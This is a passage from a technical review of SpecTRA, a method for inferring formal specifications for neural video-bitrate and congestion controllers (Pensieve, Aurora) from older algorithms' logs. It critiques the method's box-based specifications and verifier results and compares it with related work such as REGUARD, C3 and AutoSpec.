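A box can even contradict cells with plenty of data. Box C forbids a bitrate of 1850, but it includes the cell with a buffer of 8 to 12 seconds and a download time below 2, where the planner chose 1850. The formal definition rules this out because a postcondition has to include the outputs of every interesting cell in the box. Under that definition, Box C would allow all three bitrates and exceed the cap. But the published algorithm takes the union only over the cells of the cluster. Coverage doesn't reveal the mistake, since the cell lies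 inside a box and counts as covered.

The published set for Pensieve also contains contradictory specifications. One box spans buffer levels from 4 to 14.8 seconds and download times from 0.2 to 11.8 seconds, and it excludes 4300 kbps. A smaller box inside it allows 4300 kbps, so a reference chose that bitrate in at least one of the smaller box's cells. Such contradictions, and cells without enough data, probably explain why MPC satisfies the finished set on only 87% of the supported steps in its own training log. Outputs missing from the log can't be the reason, because SpecTRA inferred the set from these same steps.

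All of these errors make the specifications stricter than the references. The specifications can also be too loose. The algorithm requires a minimum number of steps per cell but no minimum per output, so a single unusual decision by a reference is enough to add a bitrate to the list.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Pensieve's four inputs give 100⁴ (100 million) cells for 77,981 logged steps. The congestion control specification uses three statistics over four time steps with p = 50, which gives 50¹² (about 2.4 × 10²⁰) cells for about 130,000 steps. In both cases, nearly all of the cells are empty.

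Inference is still possible because the logged steps are concentrated in a small part of the space. Judging by the edges of the published boxes, each cell for Pensieve spans about a third of a second of buffer and 1.3 seconds of download time. All thirty boxes fit into a corner of roughly 23,000 cells. Each download-time axis is divided into equal parts up to about 130 seconds, and more than nine tenths of those parts lie beyond every box. Parts of unequal width would use the data better. Chaudhary and colleagues say that other ways of dividing the space would also work and that they chose this one for simplicity.

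A coarser grid would put more steps in each cell, but each cell would then mix more situations and outputs, until the references rule nothing out. Leaving out inputs has a similar effect. For example, the boxes for Pensieve ignore the size of the next chunk and the previous bitrate, but MPC uses both, so two MPC decisions in the same cell can differ for a good reason that the box doesn't capture.

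The closed loop makes the shortage worse because each reference's decisions steer the system towards different states, and SpecTRA uses a cell only if both references have visited it often enough. For example, an algorithm that keeps a large buffer produces few logged steps in which the buffer is small. SpecTRA has to discard the states that only one reference reaches, which are often those in which the two would disagree.

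### Are the older algorithms right?

The discussion so far covers only whether the specifications describe the reference algorithms faithfully. The premise also depends on those algorithms being correct, which their logs can't establish.

*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) reports that Pensieve achieved 12% to 25% better average quality of experience than the best existing scheme in every scenario considered. At least some of the things Pensieve did differently from that scheme must therefore have been improvements, but a specification inferred from the older schemes could count any of them as a violation.

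Results with real viewers, however, give good reason to take the buffer-based algorithm seriously as a reference. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users and randomly assigned each session to an algorithm. They found that sophisticated or machine-learned schemes had difficulty outperforming simple buffer-based control, even when they had done well in simulators.

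But the same trial shows that the algorithms make different trade-offs. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning in situ* (2019), has these averages, which come with margins of error:

| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based | 0.19% | 16.8 |
| MPC | 0.25% | 16.8 |
| Robust MPC, a more cautious variant | 0.10% | 16.2 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.5 |

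Pensieve stalled slightly less than the buffer-based algorithm and MPC, but its picture was slightly worse. Viewers may reasonably prefer either fewer stalls or a better picture, so neither difference is an error. If Chaudhary and colleagues had chosen robust MPC as a reference, the inferred postconditions would probably have allowed lower bitrates in more states, and Pensieve would have violated a different set of specifications.

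SpecTRA partly handles disagreement between references by allowing the union of their outputs, so the specification forbids less where they disagree widely. But the algorithm treats outputs as unordered labels. If one reference outputs 300 in some cell and the other outputs 1850, the specification allows both and forbids 750, even though 750 may be a sensible compromise. The inferred congestion control specification has the same gap, since it allows raising or lowering the sending rate but not keeping it unchanged. If both references make the same mistake, the specification allows only the mistaken output.

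For congestion control, the evidence on whether older algorithms are more dependable is mixed. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to create bad conditions for each algorithm separately, within set limits. When the adversary varied the bandwidth, performance fell by 7% for Canopy and 12% for Orca, two learned controllers, and by 19% for Cubic. When it falsified the measured minimum round-trip time by up to 50%, bandwidth utilization fell by 3% for Canopy, 8% for Orca and 15% for BBR. SpecTRA uses Cubic and BBR as its two references. However, these results are limited evidence about a controller like Aurora, because Orca works on top of a conventional algorithm and Canopy's developers used formal verification during training.

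Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, found a failure in the other direction. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, BBR kept close to full capacity, while the learned controller Sage's throughput was 94% lower. Sage's developers had trained it on data from older algorithms, but in this case it still didn't behave as well as the best of them.

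The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues looked for conditions that hurt each algorithm most, while Hè and colleagues looked for conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than an alternative. Together they suggest that an older algorithm is a good standard in some conditions and a poor one in others. SpecTRA can't tell these conditions apart, because it uses only states and actions, not how well each action turned out.

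Chaudhary and colleagues anticipate the objection and offer the specifications only as guidance, since a network should imitate some behaviours of the references and avoid others. They propose using the specifications for testing, as readable descriptions of desirable behaviour, and for comparing networks. If two networks perform equally well, they consider the one that satisfies the specifications closer to what developers expect.

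This is a fair defence of the method, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the specifications reveal "previously unknown vulnerabilities" in neural controllers, since someone still has to find out whether each violation was a bad decision.

Hè and colleagues show one way to do that. Their system, REGUARD, also relies on older algorithms, but it compares results instead of individual decisions. It runs the network and several references through the same scenario e and computes the regret:

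> regret(e) = performance of the best reference in e − performance of the network in e

If every algorithm does badly, the regret is small and the network isn't at fault. If the regret is large, REGUARD compares the network's decisions with those of the successful reference and labels the states in which the network should have been more cautious or more aggressive. It doesn't correct the network when the reference isn't reliably better or the direction of the correction is unclear. From these labels it learns if-then rules whose conditions are thresholds on the inputs, much like the sides of a box. In the first round, the rules closed 80% of the performance gap for Sage and 85% for Pensieve in the scenarios that REGUARD found, without hurting performance in normal conditions. The Pensieve result is less informative about older algorithms, because its reference was an oracle that searches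 over the next several bitrate choices.

Older algorithms can supply useful rules if someone first checks where they outperform the neural controller, which requires running them side by side with it under identical conditions. For Sage, Hè and colleagues had to build a synchronized emulator that gave each algorithm its own copy of the computer network, which is far more work than collecting the logs that SpecTRA needs.

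## Video bitrate selection: thirty inferred specifications tested on Pensieve

To test SpecTRA on video streaming, Chaudhary and colleagues ran the buffer-based algorithm and MPC on 128 recorded network traces. SpecTRA inferred 30 specifications from the 77,981 logged steps. Each specification has limits on the buffer level and the last three download times. They used another 143 traces, with 27,837 steps, as a test set.

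The published list gives times in tens of seconds. Here are six of the 30 specifications with the times converted to seconds:

| No. | Buffer level | Last download | Second-last download | Third-last download | Forbidden bitrates (kbps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0–5.0 | 2.8–6.6 | 2.8–6.6 | 5.4–9.2 | 1200, 1850, 2850, 4300 |
| 12 | 4.0–5.4 | 5.4–10.5 | 1.5–6.6 | 1.5–6.6 | 1200 |
| 13 | 4.0–10.9 | 0.2–11.8 | 0.2–11.8 | 0.2–11.8 | 2850 |
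| 14 | 4.0–14.8 | 0.2–11.8 | 0.2–11.8 | 0.2–11.8 | 4300 |
| 29 | 10.9–12.0 | 0.2–5.4 | 0.2–5.4 | 4.1–7.9 | 2850, 4300 |
| 30 | 10.9–12.3 | 4.1–7.9 | 1.5–6.6 | 1.5–5.4 | 300 |

Specification 5 applies when the buffer holds little more than one chunk and recent downloads were slow. It requires the controller to choose either 300 or 750 kbps. Chaudhary and colleagues present this as the kind of intermediate case experts leave out, since the handwritten property for slow downloads covers only the extreme state where only 300 kbps is acceptable.

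Specification 30 applies when the buffer holds almost three chunks and recent downloads took a moderate time. A buffer of that size can usually absorb one slow download, so falling back to 300 kbps is less necessary. The handwritten property against the lowest bitrate doesn't apply here because it covers only cases where every recent download took less than 4 seconds.

### How the thirty specifications combine

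In one example state, the buffer holds 11.5 seconds of video, the last download took 5 seconds, and the two before it took 3 seconds each. Only boxes 14 and 30 contain this state. Specification 14 forbids 4300 kbps and specification 30 forbids 300, which leaves 750, 1200, 1850 and 2850. If the third-last download had taken 4.5 seconds instead of 3, box 29 would also contain the state, which would also rule out 2850.

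Most of the specifications are weak individually. Nine of the 30 forbid one bitrate, ten forbid two, ten forbid three, and only specification 5 forbids four.

Some of the weak ones also look strange alone. Specification 12 applies to a nearly empty buffer after a slow download, and it forbids 1200 kbps but allows 4300, even though 4300 is much more likely to stop playback. It makes sense only alongside others. With 4.5 seconds in the buffer and downloads of 6, 5 and 5 seconds, specification 12 forbids 1200, specification 2 forbids 1850, and specifications 13 and 14 forbid 2850 and 4300. The controller may then choose 300 or 750, which is sensible. But an engineer has to check every box that contains a state to learn what the set requires there, so the set is harder to read than its individual specifications.

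At least twelve of the 30 specifications are redundant because they follow from the others. One is specification 5, which Chaudhary and colleagues use as an illustration. Specification 3 covers a slightly larger box than specification 5 and forbids the same bitrates except 2850, which specification 13 already forbids there.

Box 14 contains the other 29 boxes, so a logged step has support exactly when it lies in box 14. The specifications therefore do not constrain any decision made with more than 14.8 seconds in the buffer.

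All 30 postconditions allow 750 kbps, so a controller that always chose that bitrate would satisfy the whole set and have a confidence of 1. A controller that always chose 300 kbps would violate only specification 30. The set limits how high the bitrate may go when the buffer is low, but rarely requires the controller to use a good connection.

This is a serious omission, because whiRL's counterexamples show Pensieve staying at the lowest bitrate, 300 kbps, although every download took less than 4 seconds. None of the 30 specifications can detect this, because the only one that forbids 300 kbps, specification 30, applies only if the last download took at least 4.1 seconds.

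### Support and confidence

Chaudhary and colleagues measured support and confidence for both references and for three sizes of Pensieve. The middle size has the original architecture. The big network has twice as many neurons in its second layer, and the small one replaces a convolutional layer with an ordinary one. Each entry gives the value on the training traces, then on the test traces:

| Controller | Support, inferred | Confidence, inferred | Support, handwritten | Confidence, handwritten |
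|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based | 0.95 / 0.96 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 1.0 / 0.99 |
| MPC | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.87 / 0.84 |
| Pensieve (small) | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| Pensieve (mid) | 0.31 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.93 / 0.91 |
| Pensieve (big) | 0.26 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.93 / 0.92 |

The last two columns show the two properties that Eliyahu and colleagues wrote by hand for Pensieve. Chaudhary and colleagues also tried the specifications from the 2023 verification competition, but these had zero support on the references' logs.

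For the references, the inferred set covers far more of the log than the handwritten properties do, at about the same confidence. Its confidence is also nearly the same on the test traces as on the training traces, so it describes the references about as well under network conditions that SpecTRA wasn't given. This is the experiment's best evidence that the method works for describing the references.

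The support for Pensieve is much lower. Between 69% and 87% of its steps fall outside every box.

#### Why MPC violates the set

MPC's logs helped produce these specifications, but MPC still violates them in 13% of its supported steps, or about 83 of every 1,000 steps in its training log. This can happen because a box can include cells in which a reference chose a forbidden bitrate, as the previous section explained.

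This mostly affects MPC. The buffer-based algorithm's confidence rounds to 1, so it hardly ever chose 4300 kbps inside box 14. Nearly all the choices that led SpecTRA to allow 4300 kbps in several smaller boxes must therefore have come from MPC, and specification 14 forbids them all. The same reasoning applies to 2850 kbps in box 13.

At low buffer levels, the finished set forbids high bitrates that MPC, one of the reference controllers, chose. Some of these choices may have been sound, because MPC forecasts the download speed and can predict whether a large chunk will arrive in time. So when Pensieve violates specification 13 or 14, it may be choosing the same bitrate MPC would have chosen in that state.

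#### Why the handwritten properties cover more of the small network's steps

On the small Pensieve network, the handwritten properties have a support of 0.27 on the training traces, compared with 0.17 for the inferred set. This is probably because the handwritten property for fast downloads has no upper limit on the buffer level, while the inferred properties only cover levels up to 14.8 seconds.

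Each chunk adds four seconds of video, so the buffer grows whenever a download takes less than four seconds. A controller that picks bitrates that are low for its connection downloads chunks quickly and soon has more than 14.8 seconds stored. It then leaves box 14 but still meets the handwritten precondition. The small network seems to do this much of the time.

The buffer-based algorithm instead raises the bitrate as the buffer fills, so its buffer mostly stays below 15 seconds. A buffer stays steady only if downloads take about four seconds on average, so a series of downloads that all take less than four seconds is rare. This would explain why the handwritten properties cover only 3% of the algorithm's training steps.

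SpecTRA's boxes thus cover states that the references visit often, but Pensieve's own decisions take it to different states. More logs from the same two references would help little, because SpecTRA keeps only cells that both references visit, and the buffer-based algorithm rarely visits the states where Pensieve is for most of its steps.

#### Comparing properties of whole runs with single steps

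The confidence figures for the handwritten properties need careful interpretation, because the experts wrote these properties for whole runs. For example, one property quoted by Jin and colleagues is that the network "should eventually not choose the worst resolution". Chaudhary and colleagues converted such properties into conditions on individual steps to compare them with their own, and acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable.

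The converted property is stricter than the original. If Pensieve fetches one chunk at 300 kbps on a fast connection and the next at 1850 kbps, it satisfies the original property, but the first step counts as a violation in the table. The small network's confidence of 0.86 therefore doesn't measure how often the network breaks the property the experts intended.

The handwritten properties are meant to find faults in Pensieve, and a specification that finds faults will have lower confidence on a faulty network, so lower confidence on Pensieve would not show that they are worse. Confidence on the references is a fairer comparison, and the two approaches are almost equal on it. The inferred set's advantage over the handwritten properties is its higher support on the references' logs.

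### What the verifier found

Chaudhary and colleagues then gave all 30 specifications to the verifier α,β-CROWN, one at a time, with a limit of ten minutes each.

| Network | Proven | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (small) | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Pensieve (mid) | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Pensieve (big) | 1 | 28 | 1 |

The verifier proved 8 of the 90 cases and refuted 70. The smaller networks did slightly better, but with only one network of each size, it is hard to say whether size was the cause.

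These are the same networks that satisfied the set in 96% to 99% of their supported steps. The two results are compatible because confidence is a share of logged steps, while one bad input is enough for a verifier to refute a whole specification. For example, if 30 non-overlapping boxes each contained 1,000 logged steps and the network made one forbidden choice in each box, its confidence would be 99.9%, but all 30 specifications would be false.

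The logs already contained counterexamples to the set as a whole, because a confidence below 1 means that some logged steps violate a specification. For the mid-sized network, about 310 of every 1,000 training steps meet a specification's precondition, and about 12 of those violate its postcondition. The verifier went further by showing that most of the individual specifications fail and by proving a few others.

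The number of refuted specifications also overstates the number of separate faults, because the boxes overlap heavily. A network with 28 refuted specifications may have only a few faults. For example, if a network chooses 4300 kbps with 4.5 seconds in the buffer after downloads of 6, 5 and 6 seconds, that one decision violates at least five specifications (1, 3, 5, 8 and 14).

The weak postconditions make high confidence easy to get. Of the 30 specifications, 29 allow both 300 and 750 kbps, so a network that mostly chooses low bitrates will score close to 1. High confidence should therefore count for less than the proofs.

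### Inputs that the specifications leave out

Proofs also failed because the specifications bound only four of Pensieve's inputs. The verifier also needs limits for the rest, including past throughputs, the previous bitrate and the sizes of the next chunk. Chaudhary and colleagues let each of these take any value within its range in the logs used for inference. To pass, the network has to make an allowed choice for every combination of those values.

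This requirement is much stronger than the one tested on the logs, and in some states it is unreasonable. Suppose the buffer holds 9 seconds of video and the last four-second chunk took 5 seconds to download. If that chunk had a bitrate of 4300 kbps, it contained 17,200 kilobits, so the connection carried 3,440 kbps. If its bitrate was 300 kbps, it contained 1,200 kilobits, and the connection carried only 240 kbps. A chunk at 2850 kbps would arrive in about 3.3 seconds on the faster connection, well before the buffer runs out, but would take almost 48 seconds on the slower one.

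A good controller should treat these two cases differently, and Pensieve has the inputs to do so. But specification 13 forbids 2850 in both cases if the earlier downloads were also within its limits. The buffer-based algorithm easily satisfies such a rule because it uses only the buffer level, but a network that makes sensible use of its other inputs is more likely to break it.

The verifier can also combine values in ways that no real run would produce. A chunk's size equals its download time multiplied by the throughput during the download, so these values can't vary independently, but a box allows them to. If a download time of 11.8 seconds and a throughput of 4,000 kbps both occur somewhere in the logs, the verifier may assign both to the same chunk. That chunk would contain 47,200 kilobits, nearly three times as much as a typical chunk at the highest bitrate. Training would not have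 prepared the network for such an input, and a bad bitrate choice there would harm no viewer.

It is unclear how many of the 70 refutations depend on impossible inputs. They prove that the specifications are false as stated for inputs within the given ranges, but not that 70 bad decisions could happen in a real video session. The eight proofs cover impossible input combinations as well as real ones, so they are stronger than a viewer needs, as long as the other inputs stay within the ranges from the logs. A video with unusually large chunks could fall outside those ranges.

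### Two counterexamples

Chaudhary and colleagues also searched for especially bad decisions by the big network, in which it picks the lowest or highest bitrate when the specifications forbid it. They used projected gradient descent, which starts from an input inside the box and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the target bitrate's score. Whenever a step leaves the box, the method moves the input back to the nearest point inside. They report that similar counterexamples exist for the other two networks.

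In one counterexample, the network picks 300 kbps even though the buffer is fairly full and only the last download was slow. The specification it violates must be number 30, so the buffer holds between 10.9 and 12.3 seconds of video and the last download took between 4.1 and 7.9 seconds. Chaudhary and colleagues consider the choice too conservative and point out that the buffer-based algorithm can choose 1850 kbps in this case.

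Whether they are right depends on the bitrate of the last chunk, which the published counterexample leaves out. If that bitrate was high, the connection is fast and 300 kbps is needlessly low. But if the last chunk had a bitrate of 300 kbps and took 6 seconds to arrive, the connection carried only 200 kbps. At that speed, the next chunk would take 15 seconds to download if encoded at 750 kbps and 37 seconds if encoded at 1850 kbps, while the buffer can hold at most 12.3 seconds under this specification. Unless the connection got faster, playback would stop at any bitrate above 300 kbps. The specification would then forbid the only safe choice, and following the buffer-based algorithm would cause a long interruption.

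The other counterexample is more convincing. In it, the buffer holds one chunk, the last download took 11.8 seconds, and the two before it took 0.2 seconds each. The network picks 4300 kbps, while the buffer-based algorithm would pick 300 kbps.

The three download times lie exactly at the edges of box 14, so the search ended in a corner of the box. Such a state can occur. If a video's first two chunks take 0.2 seconds each to download, the buffer then holds 7.8 seconds of video. If the third takes 11.8 seconds, playback stops for 4 seconds, and when the chunk arrives the buffer holds exactly one chunk.

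Choosing 4,300 kbps at that point is risky. Even if the slow chunk had the highest bitrate, it arrived at only about 1,460 kbps. At that speed, the next chunk would take another 11.8 seconds, and the viewer would wait almost 8 seconds more. The viewer avoids another wait only if the connection has recovered to at least 4,300 kbps, which is possible, since the first two chunks arrived at 6,000 kbps or more.

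It is unclear what throughput inputs the network received. If the search paired the 11.8-second download with a high throughput for the same chunk, the inputs contradicted each other in a way that would not occur in a real session. Chaudhary and colleagues could settle this by reproducing the three downloads on a suitable trace in the simulator they already used for the logs, then continuing once with Pensieve and once with the buffer-based algorithm.

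## Congestion control: one inferred specification tested on Aurora

For video streaming, Chaudhary and colleagues ran both reference algorithms in Pensieve's training environment. They couldn't easily do the same for congestion control, because BBR and Cubic are part of the operating system's kernel and Aurora learns in a separate simulator. Instead, they took existing logs from Pantheon and kept only the steps whose statistics fall within Aurora's usual training range. This left about 130,000 steps for inference and 40,000 for testing.

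Aurora's original simulator draws bandwidth and latency at random, so its simulated networks differ from those in the Pantheon logs. To reduce this difference, Chaudhary and colleagues retrained Aurora in a simulator that replays bandwidth from 11 Pantheon traces. They varied delay, loss and queue size to create 18 network conditions, 13 for training and 5 for testing. They compared three neural networks: the original Aurora, a retrained one of the same size ("mid"), and a retrained one with half as many neurons in each hidden layer ("small").

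Under the test conditions, the retrained mid-sized network earned a reward of only 1,380, compared with 3,274 for the original Aurora and 3,279 for the small network. An untrained network with random weights earned 631. A useful specification should show that the mid-sized network is much worse than the other two trained controllers.

### A very large box

SpecTRA needs a finite list of outputs, but Aurora outputs a real number. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore kept only its sign: +, − or 0. From the logs SpecTRA then inferred a single specification, with limits on Aurora's three statistics over the last four steps:

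| Input | Last step | Second-last | Third-last | Fourth-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency gradient | −1.0 to 0.29 | −0.78 to 0.07 | −0.78 to 0.29 | −1.0 to 0.29 |
| Latency ratio | 1.0 to 1.88 | 1.0 to 1.88 | 1.0 to 1.88 | 1.0 to 1.88 |
| Sending ratio | 0 to 17.18 | 0 to 17.18 | 0 to 17.18 | 0 to 17.18 |

The postcondition is that the change in sending rate must be + or −.

At a sending ratio of 17.18, about 94% of packets are lost. The lower limit of 0 has no physical meaning because the ratio is never smaller than 1, as Amir and colleagues point out. The box therefore covers conditions from an idle link to one that loses nearly all its packets.

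The handwritten property for an excellent network has a far smaller box, with latency gradients within 0.01 of zero, latency ratios of at most 1.01 and sending ratios of exactly 1. For the most recent step, the inferred interval is about 64 times as wide for the latency gradient and 88 times as wide for the latency ratio. Chaudhary and colleagues call the handwritten property conservative and suggest this is because people designed it by hand.

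But the box is narrow for a good reason. On an idle link the sender is wasting capacity, so it should change its rate. If the latency ratio is steady at 1.2 and no packets are lost, however, the sender may have found the right rate. Keeping that rate is then sensible, but the inferred specification forbids it.

SpecTRA could hardly have found the handwritten rule with these settings because the grid was too coarse. The edges of the inferred box suggest that each cell spans about 0.2 in latency gradient, so the whole handwritten range fits within a tenth of one cell. SpecTRA therefore groups an excellent network with a slightly congested one, along with the references' actions in both.

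### What the specification forbids

The specification forbids only an output of exactly zero. A controller can double its rate while losing most of its packets, or cut its rate on an idle link, and still satisfy it. Aurora's best-known fault is to lower its rate to the minimum on an idle link and stay there. This also satisfies the specification, because every output along the way is negative.

SpecTRA tries single outputs before pairs, so it first looked for regions where both references only raised the rate or only lowered it. It found none large enough to keep, and the inferred specification therefore gives no guidance on whether to raise or lower the rate, which is most of what a congestion controller has to decide.

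The support and confidence figures look excellent for Aurora all the same. Each entry gives the value on the training data, then on the test data:

| Controller | Support, inferred | Confidence, inferred | Support, handwritten | Confidence, handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBR | 0.89 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.43 / 0.38 |
| Cubic | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.001 / 0.07 | 0.29 / 0.42 |
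| Aurora (small) | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Aurora (mid) | 0.98 / 0.96 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.17 / 0.34 | 0.03 / 0.01 |
| Original Aurora | 1.0 / 0.99 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 1.0 / 0.05 |

All three versions of Aurora have a confidence of 1.0, but the untrained network would almost certainly score 1.0 as well, because a network with a real-valued output almost never produces exactly zero.

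The reference algorithms do worse on a specification inferred from their own logs. A step violates it only when the algorithm keeps its rate unchanged, so one minus the confidence is the share of supported steps in which that happened. For BBR it was 25% of supported training steps, and for Cubic 18%. SpecTRA is based on the premise that such algorithms show how a controller should behave, but this specification forbids something that both of them do about a fifth of the time.

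These steps must come from cells inside the box but outside the cluster that produced it, because no cell in the cluster contains a zero. The references probably produced all three outputs in some of these cells, which an engineer would read as evidence that any direction may be acceptable there.

The mid-sized network's results show that the confidence of 1.0 means little. The handwritten properties apply to 34% of its test steps, and it violates them in 99% of those. It almost never outputs zero, so it must be changing its rate in the wrong direction, either lowering it when network conditions are excellent or raising it under heavy loss. Either would fit its low reward. The original Aurora also violates the handwritten properties in 95% of the test steps where they apply, but they apply to only 5% of its steps.

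These are again single-step versions of properties meant for whole runs, but they distinguish the bad controller from the two good ones far better than the inferred specification, on which all three score the same.

### Dead bands and bins

Much of the problem comes from reducing the output to its sign. Rises of 0.1% and 50% get the same label, while a rise of 0.1% and a fall of 0.1% get opposite labels. Possible remedies include adding a dead band, a small range around zero that counts as "unchanged", or sorting the changes into several bins by size.

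The following changes in sending rate are invented. Each row stands for one cell and lists the changes that the two references made there.

| Logged changes | Sign only | Dead band of 1% | Five bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle link: +4%, +2%, +0.3%, −0.2% | +, − | +, 0 | within 1%; rise of 1–10% |
| Congested link: −30%, −5%, −0.4%, +0.1% | +, − | −, 0 | fall over 10%; fall of 1–10%; within 1% |

With signs alone, the two cells look identical, and SpecTRA would merge them into one specification that forbids only zero. With a dead band, they yield two rules close to what an expert would write. One forbids cutting the rate by more than 1% on an idle link, and the other forbids raising it by more than 1% on a congested link. The five bins also forbid raising the rate by more than 10% on the idle link.

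How wide should the band be? *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the paper that introduced Aurora, gives the rule that turns an output a into a new rate:

> new rate = old rate × (1 + 0.025a) if a is zero or positive
>
> new rate = old rate ÷ (1 − 0.025a) if a is negative

An output of 0.4 therefore raises the rate by 1%, and a dead band of 1% covers outputs from about −0.4 to 0.4. Aurora would need an output of about −4.4 to cut its rate by 10% in one step. A reference that reacts to congestion with one large cut could produce a rule that Aurora can satisfy only with an extreme output, even if Aurora reaches the same rate over several steps. The bins must suit the step sizes of both the references and the network.

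More bins also spread the same logged steps over more outputs, so each cell needs more data before a missing output is informative. SpecTRA would still treat the bins as unordered labels. If it instead allowed everything between two allowed outputs, "+ or −" would become "anything", and the published specification would no longer rule out any output.

### Three timeouts

Chaudhary and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the specification for each of the three networks, again with a ten-minute limit, and it timed out every time. They conclude that the specifications are challenging for current verifiers and could guide the design of better ones.

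The difficulty is partly technical. As far as the researchers knew, α,β-CROWN could not split cases by neuron for networks with a real-valued output, so they had it split the input box instead. With Aurora's usual 30 inputs, halving each input's interval once produces more than a billion pieces.

The specification itself is probably the larger obstacle. If the network raises the rate for one input in the box and lowers it for another, its output must be zero at some point on the straight line between them, because the output changes continuously. That point also lies in the box, so the network violates the specification there.

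The specification can therefore hold throughout the box only if the network always raises the rate there or always lowers it. Such a network would be useless, because the box includes both idle and heavily congested links. The original and small Auroras earn about five times the reward of an untrained network, so they almost certainly raise the rate in some parts of the box and lower it in others, which would make the specification false for them.

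A verifier that works with bounds never finishes the proof for such a question, because any piece of the box that the zero line crosses, however small, has outputs on both sides of zero. A counterexample has to produce an output of exactly zero, and in finite-precision arithmetic the computed output may skip from a tiny positive number to a tiny negative one. Whether the deployed network ever outputs exactly zero therefore depends partly on rounding.

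The timeouts leave open whether Aurora moves its rate in the right direction across the box, but neither a proof nor a counterexample would have answered that. In 2021, Amir and colleagues reported proofs, obtained with the second version of whiRL, that Aurora always eventually raises its rate after a history of excellent conditions and eventually lowers it after a history of poor ones. The first result is hard to reconcile with the loop Eliyahu and colleagues had found, in which Aurora never raises its rate, unless the two teams checked different networks or defined the property differently.

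### Controllers trained and checked against written properties

Other researchers have written properties by hand that centre on direction. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) started from Orca, a learned controller that works on top of Cubic. Cubic computes a congestion window, the number of packets that may be in transit at once, and Orca's network multiplies this window at regular intervals by a factor between one quarter and four. On hand-built network traces, Yang and colleagues saw Orca repeatedly shrink the window to below 50 when delays were low and Cubic proposed more than 100. They also saw Orca's behaviour change drastically when the measured delay contained noise of up to 5%.

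They turned these faults into properties. Queueing delay here runs from 0 to 1:

- If all recent delays are between 0.75 and 1, the window must not grow.
- If all recent delays are between 0 and 0.25, the window must not shrink.
- If the measured delay is off by up to 5%, the window may change by at most 1%.

The first two have boxes as preconditions, but they are almost the reverse of SpecTRA's specification. A controller that keeps its window unchanged satisfies both but violates SpecTRA's. One that speeds up in heavy congestion violates the first but satisfies SpecTRA's. Yang and colleagues require no particular direction of change between 0.25 and 0.75.

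C3 uses a verifier during training as well as afterwards. At each step the verifier computes an interval that contains every change the network could make to the window for delays in the box. The network's bonus is the share of that interval the property allows. For example, if the interval runs from −6 to +2 packets and the property says the window must not grow, the bonus is 6/8, or 0.75. The total reward is three quarters Orca's usual reward and one quarter this bonus. A pass-or-fail bonus would give the network little to learn from, because early in training it would nearly always fail.

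After C3 was trained, the verifier could certify its high-delay property in 50% to 66% of steps and its low-delay property in 62% to 71%. Orca's rates were lower by a factor of 1.8 to 6.5. For the noise property, C3 reached 44% to 70% and Orca less than 5%. These certificates are narrower than a proof over a whole box, because only the delay varies and the other inputs keep their values from that step. Fixing the other inputs avoids the impossible input combinations that complicated the Pensieve results, but the certificates cover only inputs near states the controller visited.

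Orca's own training moved it away from the property, since the bonus that the verifier would have given it fell as its usual reward rose. C3, which was trained with the bonus, cut the 95th-percentile delay by up to 78% compared with Orca, but on links with deep queues and highly variable bandwidth it used 7.5% less of the capacity. When Yang and colleagues raised the bonus to three quarters of the reward, delays fell by another 42% and utilization by 10.1%. A property taken from a poor source would affect the controller just as strongly.

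The final version of this work has the title *Canopy* and keeps the verifier in the training loop.

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, also take their properties from experts, but ask less of them. For a monotonic trend, the engineer picks an input, the expected direction and two tolerances: how far the input may move, and how far the output may move the wrong way before it counts as a violation. One example is that higher loss should not increase the sending rate. They apply the method to Aurora by comparing the outputs of two copies of the network, so they don't have to reduce the output to its sign. The second tolerance works much like a dead band. They concede that a network with a constant output satisfies such properties trivially, and recommend using the properties as safety checks for controllers that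 already perform well.

All of these properties except those of Amir and colleagues concern single decisions. Yang and colleagues say that properties of action sequences would need a model of the network environment, which generally requires strong assumptions. For the same reason, Hè and colleagues searched for bad runs in an emulator instead of using formal verification.

Zangooei and colleagues also mention an option closer to SpecTRA's idea, which is to compare the network directly with a safe baseline policy and search for states where the two act very differently. This would measure the size of a disagreement as well as its sign. But using BBR or Cubic as the baseline would require translating the kernel code into a form that a verifier accepts, and Chaudhary and colleagues used logs to avoid that work.

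## Throughput prediction: specifications learned with decision trees

SpecTRA needed reference algorithms because a log doesn't show which bitrate or sending rate would have been right. A forecast of a connection's speed, however, can be checked against the next measurement. AutoSpec, Jin and colleagues' system, infers specifications from recorded inputs paired with their outcomes, so its specifications don't reproduce an older algorithm's mistakes.

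AutoSpec addresses networks that predict a number or assign a label, not neural controllers. Another part of the system determines how to use the result. A video player could use a throughput forecast to choose a bitrate, but the AutoSpec experiments contain no such feedback loop, so the network's predictions could not affect the recorded inputs.

Jin and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in September 2024 and later revised it heavily. The revision dates from December 2024 or later, since it cites the SpecTRA paper, which Chaudhary and colleagues posted that month. The numbers below come from the revision unless otherwise noted.

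### From a tree to a set of boxes

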